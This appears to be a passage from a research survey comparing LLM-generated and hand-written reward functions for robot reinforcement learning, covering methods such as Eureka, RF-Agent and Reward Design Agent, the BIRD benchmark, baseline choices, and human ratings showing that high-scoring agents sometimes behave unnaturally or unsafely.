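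The new penalty is odd because it shrinks as the hand spins the object faster above the speed limit of 0.5. It is 0.2 just above the limit but only 0.016 at a speed of 1. The loop selects rewards by how well the agents trained with them perform, so it can keep a term like this even if the term makes little sense by itself.

### Which signal picks the winner

Supervised methods use the benchmark score during the search. Eureka keeps the reward whose agent scores highest in each round. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps every reward in a branching tree, so a mediocre early reward can still lead to a good later one. It picks a branch based on both its scores and how little the search has explored it. The language model then makes one of five kinds of change, such as altering the reward's structure, adjusting its weights or borrowing components from a successful reward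 elsewhere in the tree.

Unsupervised methods do not use the benchmark score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can process images to split the instruction into subtasks, observe the trained agent and grade each subtask. LEARN-Opt, from *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), uses a language model to generate measures of success from a written description. It then selects the best candidate by a vote across three sets of these measures.

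Calling Reward Design Agent "unsupervised" is slightly inaccurate. Its search doesn't use the score, but its prompts include the code that produces the score by checking whether the trained agent has succeeded. The prompts also tell the language model to include a large bonus for success. In one of its rewards for a humanoid robot that delivers a package, the success bonus is 8, while the other eleven components together can add at most 1.1 per step.

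### Three kinds of human baseline

A paper that compares generated rewards with "human" ones may mean any of three things:

- A sparse success signal gives 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. A person has defined the goal but offers no guidance towards it.
- A benchmark's dense reward gives partial credit along the way. The benchmark's developers wrote it to make the task learnable.
- An expert's tuned reward has features and weights that somebody adjusted for the task at hand.

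None of these is the same as hand-picked features with learned weights, the baseline in the experiments on selecting features from demonstrations.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used a sparse signal and hand-written rewards with tuned bonuses in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On a five-by-five grid, the agent succeeded 99.8% of the time with the sparse signal alone, so no other reward could improve on it by much. On an eight-by-eight grid, it succeeded 2.3% of the time with the sparse signal and 97.6% with a generated reward, after revision. Beating a sparse signal is therefore weak evidence that a reward is good unless you know how hard the task is without guidance.

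The results were different in a task where the agent has to get past lava:

| Reward | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse signal | 64.4% |
| Hand-written, with tuned bonuses | 63.1% |
| Generated and revised | 54.4% |
| Generated once | 38.2% |

The hand-written reward did better than both generated rewards, but no better than the sparse reward alone. Success rates varied by 14 to 24 percentage points between runs, so the only reasonably clear result is that the unrevised generated reward performed poorly.

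Some papers build two baselines into a single number. Ma and colleagues introduced a human-normalised score:

(generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

A normalised score of 0 means that the generated reward did as well as the sparse signal, and 1 means that it did as well as the benchmark's hand-written dense reward. Gao and colleagues report an average of 2.68 for their method over seven tasks with GPT-4o, but more than half of that comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The sparse signal scored 0.04 there, the hand-written reward 0.11 and the generated reward 0.79, so the normalised score is (0.79 − 0.04)/(0.11 − 0.04), or 10.7. The average over the other six tasks is about 1.34.

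The human reward's score on the cabinet task also varied by 0.07 between runs, as much as the gap in the denominator. A weak hand-written reward can therefore dominate an average meant to measure the quality of the generated rewards.

Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten two-handed manipulation tasks, which they grouped by how well the benchmark's human-written rewards worked. All the language-model methods did well on the tasks where those rewards worked badly. On the tasks where the human-written rewards worked well, RF-Agent matched them or did slightly better, but Eureka and another method, REvolve, had less than half the success rate of the human-written rewards on tasks such as stacking blocks.

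### Eureka's comparison in 2023

The best-known comparison is still the original one by Ma and colleagues. Their method, Eureka, used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of dexterous hands. The human baseline was the dense reward that each task's designers had written and supplied with it. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. According to the detailed results, Eureka equalled or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to count ties as wins.

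The benchmarks' developers had tuned the training settings to make their own rewards work, which favoured the human-written rewards. Eureka had a different advantage, because it selected its final rewards using the same task measure that was later used to evaluate them.

The result also depends on the language model. When Gao and colleagues ran Eureka with the small model GPT-4o-mini, it averaged a human-normalised score of 0.63, lower than the human-written rewards scored. With GPT-4o it averaged 2.00, although the cabinet task again accounted for about half the total. Both models are now old, and a modern one would probably need fewer attempts to write a working reward.

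### Reward Design Agent's comparison in 2026

Lee and colleagues compared Reward Design Agent with Eureka and with two human baselines, and had GPT-5 write the generated rewards. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. For alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the written instruction, GPT-4.1 watched videos and gave marks out of five, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for 12 tabletop tasks were:

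| Reward | Success | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse success signal | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Reward Design Agent succeeded about five times as often as the sparse signal. Its improvement over the dense reward was much smaller but still substantial, from 74% to 90%.

The gap was larger on four humanoid tasks, where the human-designed rewards led to 8% success and Reward Design Agent's to 42%. Eureka's success rate was slightly higher, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method has lower raw success than Eureka on some tasks. Their main claim is about alignment, on which Reward Design Agent scored 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and the human-designed rewards 0.25.

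The package task shows where the difference came from. Eureka's humanoid threw the package to its destination. With an early reward from Reward Design Agent, the robot leaned on the box with its torso, which achieved full success but an alignment of only 0.30. The model used to evaluate the video identified poor contact between the hands and the box. Reward Design Agent then added the lower of the two hands' contact scores as a feature and multiplied the pushing reward by it. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of the pushing reward. Alignment rose to 0.68 over the following rounds.

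Here the loop detected and repaired an omission in the reward. Multiplying the terms for pushing and hand contact prevents the robot from making up for poor contact by pushing harder, which a weighted sum would have allowed. But the instruction had already asked for both hands on the box, so the model only had to detect that the reward missed a stated requirement, which is easier than detecting an unstated one.

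The instruction also makes the human-designed reward look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues wrote the task descriptions because the benchmark had none, and the benchmark's success test requires only that the package end up within 0.1 metres of the target. The low alignment score is therefore partly due to a request the human designers never received, though that can't explain the 8% success rate.

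### How many attempts did the human designers get?

The generated rewards in these comparisons are the best programs found in large searches. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, or 400 reward programs in total. Gao and colleagues allowed 80 programs on one benchmark and 512 on the other. Reward Design Agent trained agents on 20 programs for each tabletop task and 40 for each humanoid task. A single humanoid search took 240 to 360 GPU-hours.

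Nobody knows how many training runs went into the benchmarks' own rewards. Their designers may have made more attempts than the language models or far fewer. They also finished before the comparisons began, so they couldn't revise their rewards for the algorithm and training time used. Booth and colleagues found in their grid world that a reward that works in one setup can be a poor choice in another. None of these comparisons gave an expert the same number of training runs as the language model and the same feedback after each, as a like-for-like test would.

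On two difficult tasks, Lee and colleagues' method succeeded much more often when it tried more rewards in each of its five rounds. The average success rate was 20% with one reward per round, 51% with two and 100% with eight.

LEARN-Opt's results show what happens without this selection. Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete searches for each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano, and compared the results with each task's original hand-written reward:

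| Task and measure | Original reward | Average of ten searches | Best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole: squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged running: speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid running: speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

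The average search produced a worse reward than the original on every task. The best of ten searches beat the original on four tasks, though the difference for hovering is well within the variation between runs. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best search using the same external measures that appear in the table. LEARN-Opt is meant for situations where no such measure exists, so a user could run ten searches but would have no equally reliable way to pick the best one.

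Such inconsistency can come from differences between the generated rewards or between training runs. On the eight-by-eight key-and-door grid, Wang and colleagues traced almost all of it to the rewards. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across generated rewards, but only 0.3 across repeated training on the same reward. In simulated robot tasks, which are closer to LEARN-Opt's, they estimated that training and unexplained variation contributed more than differences between rewards.

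### Which parts of the loop help?

Papers on iterative reward design typically use different language models, training algorithms and feedback, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which implements 14 published methods as different settings of the same program. The researchers compared six of these methods on 21 tasks involving simple simulated bodies, tabletop manipulation, a robot arm that cares for a patient (Assistax), and a humanoid that walks and crawls (HumanoidBench). Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the six methods trained 40 agents per search.

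REvolve, which keeps separate populations of rewards and combines the better ones, did best overall, although Reward Design Agent beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The sixth method, CARD, trained about a tenth as much and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected.

They also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

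- grading the agent at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

With 30 tests, perhaps one of these results could be due to chance. More elaborate ideas, such as keeping a population of 16 rewards or adding tips on reward engineering to the prompt, had small or inconclusive effects.

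Revising reward programs did not always help. The researchers gave Eureka a budget of 16 candidates and divided them in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division made no difference on seven of ten manipulation tasks. On the other three, a single round did worst, so feedback helped there. Wang and colleagues likewise found that writing four rewards and keeping the best was competitive with revising one. When they gave the model writing rewards in one shot the same advice about common mistakes as the model revising them, revision showed no reliable advantage in any of six comparisons.

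Later rounds in BIRD also brought smaller gains. The researchers say this is because most of the programs are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If that is right, the first draft largely determines which features are used, and a feature missing from it may well stay missing.

The researchers then tried 24 variations on Reward Design Agent and kept what worked. The resulting method adds five simple choices to the original. It came second in the overall ranking, behind a version that differs only in using the benchmark's signal to rank candidates. The order stayed the same when they left out the tasks used in development.

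These rankings compare generated rewards only with one another, because none of the competing methods trained its agents on the benchmark's hand-written reward. The supervised methods that ranked candidates did so by how much hand-written reward their agents earned, except on the manipulation tasks, which have their own success test.

### Do high-scoring agents do what people want?

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected) on five-point scales, without knowing which method had produced each clip. The table shows the rank correlation between the completion ratings and the benchmark's scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

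| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop manipulation (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Patient care (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

Human ratings and the score correlated least on the patient-care and humanoid tasks, for opposite reasons. On the patient-care tasks, people rated the behavior higher than the score did, with an average of 0.45 against 0.24. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place, so the score may well be more accurate here. On the humanoid tasks, people's ratings were much lower than the score, with an average of 0.10 against 0.33, because the score included credit for movements that people didn't regard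 as walking or crawling.

Nine of the 67 agents in the humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the return that counts as success under the benchmark's hand-written reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The walking agents, for example, flailed their limbs. The hand-written reward for walking combines upright posture, speed towards a target of one metre per second and low effort, and has no feature for a normal gait.

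A learning algorithm might have found these movements by accident, so the researchers also wrote two simple control programs by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained agents. The fault is therefore in the reference reward, which any sufficiently capable agent could exploit, whether it trained on a generated reward or directly on the human-written one.

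In a more dangerous example from the patient-care tasks, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, though it omits gait. Those terms evidently didn't penalize a crushing force enough, perhaps because a brief peak counts for little in a total over 1,000 steps. The robot scored poorly on a separate reward in the same benchmark that is meant to reflect human preferences.

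These findings make higher benchmark scores weaker evidence that generated rewards are better than hand-written ones. If an agent can score well by hopping backward, a higher score may just mean that it hops more effectively. But the findings don't show that hand-written rewards would have produced better behaviour, because the raters only saw clips of agents trained on generated rewards.

Two raters are enough to support only some of these conclusions. The hopping program's score and the force on the patient's arm were measured, so they don't depend on the raters' opinions. The raters gave the humanoids the lowest possible mark in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings, and most people would probably agree with them.

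The ratings are much weaker evidence about how natural the other robots looked. Both raters co-wrote the study, so they knew its purpose. They both rated naturalness on only 17 clips, and their ratings correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.83 for completion. There were only two humanoid tasks, and the interval for patient care is too wide to tell whether people agreed with the score less there than on the tabletop tasks.

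Models that judge videos have the same difficulty with things a camera doesn't show. Measured against the benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings were about as accurate as the human raters' for poor and middling agents. For high-scoring agents, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. An unsupervised search relies on such a judge to choose between its best candidates, the group it rated least accurately. The researchers suggest giving the judge measurements such as speed as well as video. For the scratching robot, the useful measurement would have been contact force, which the simulator was already recording.
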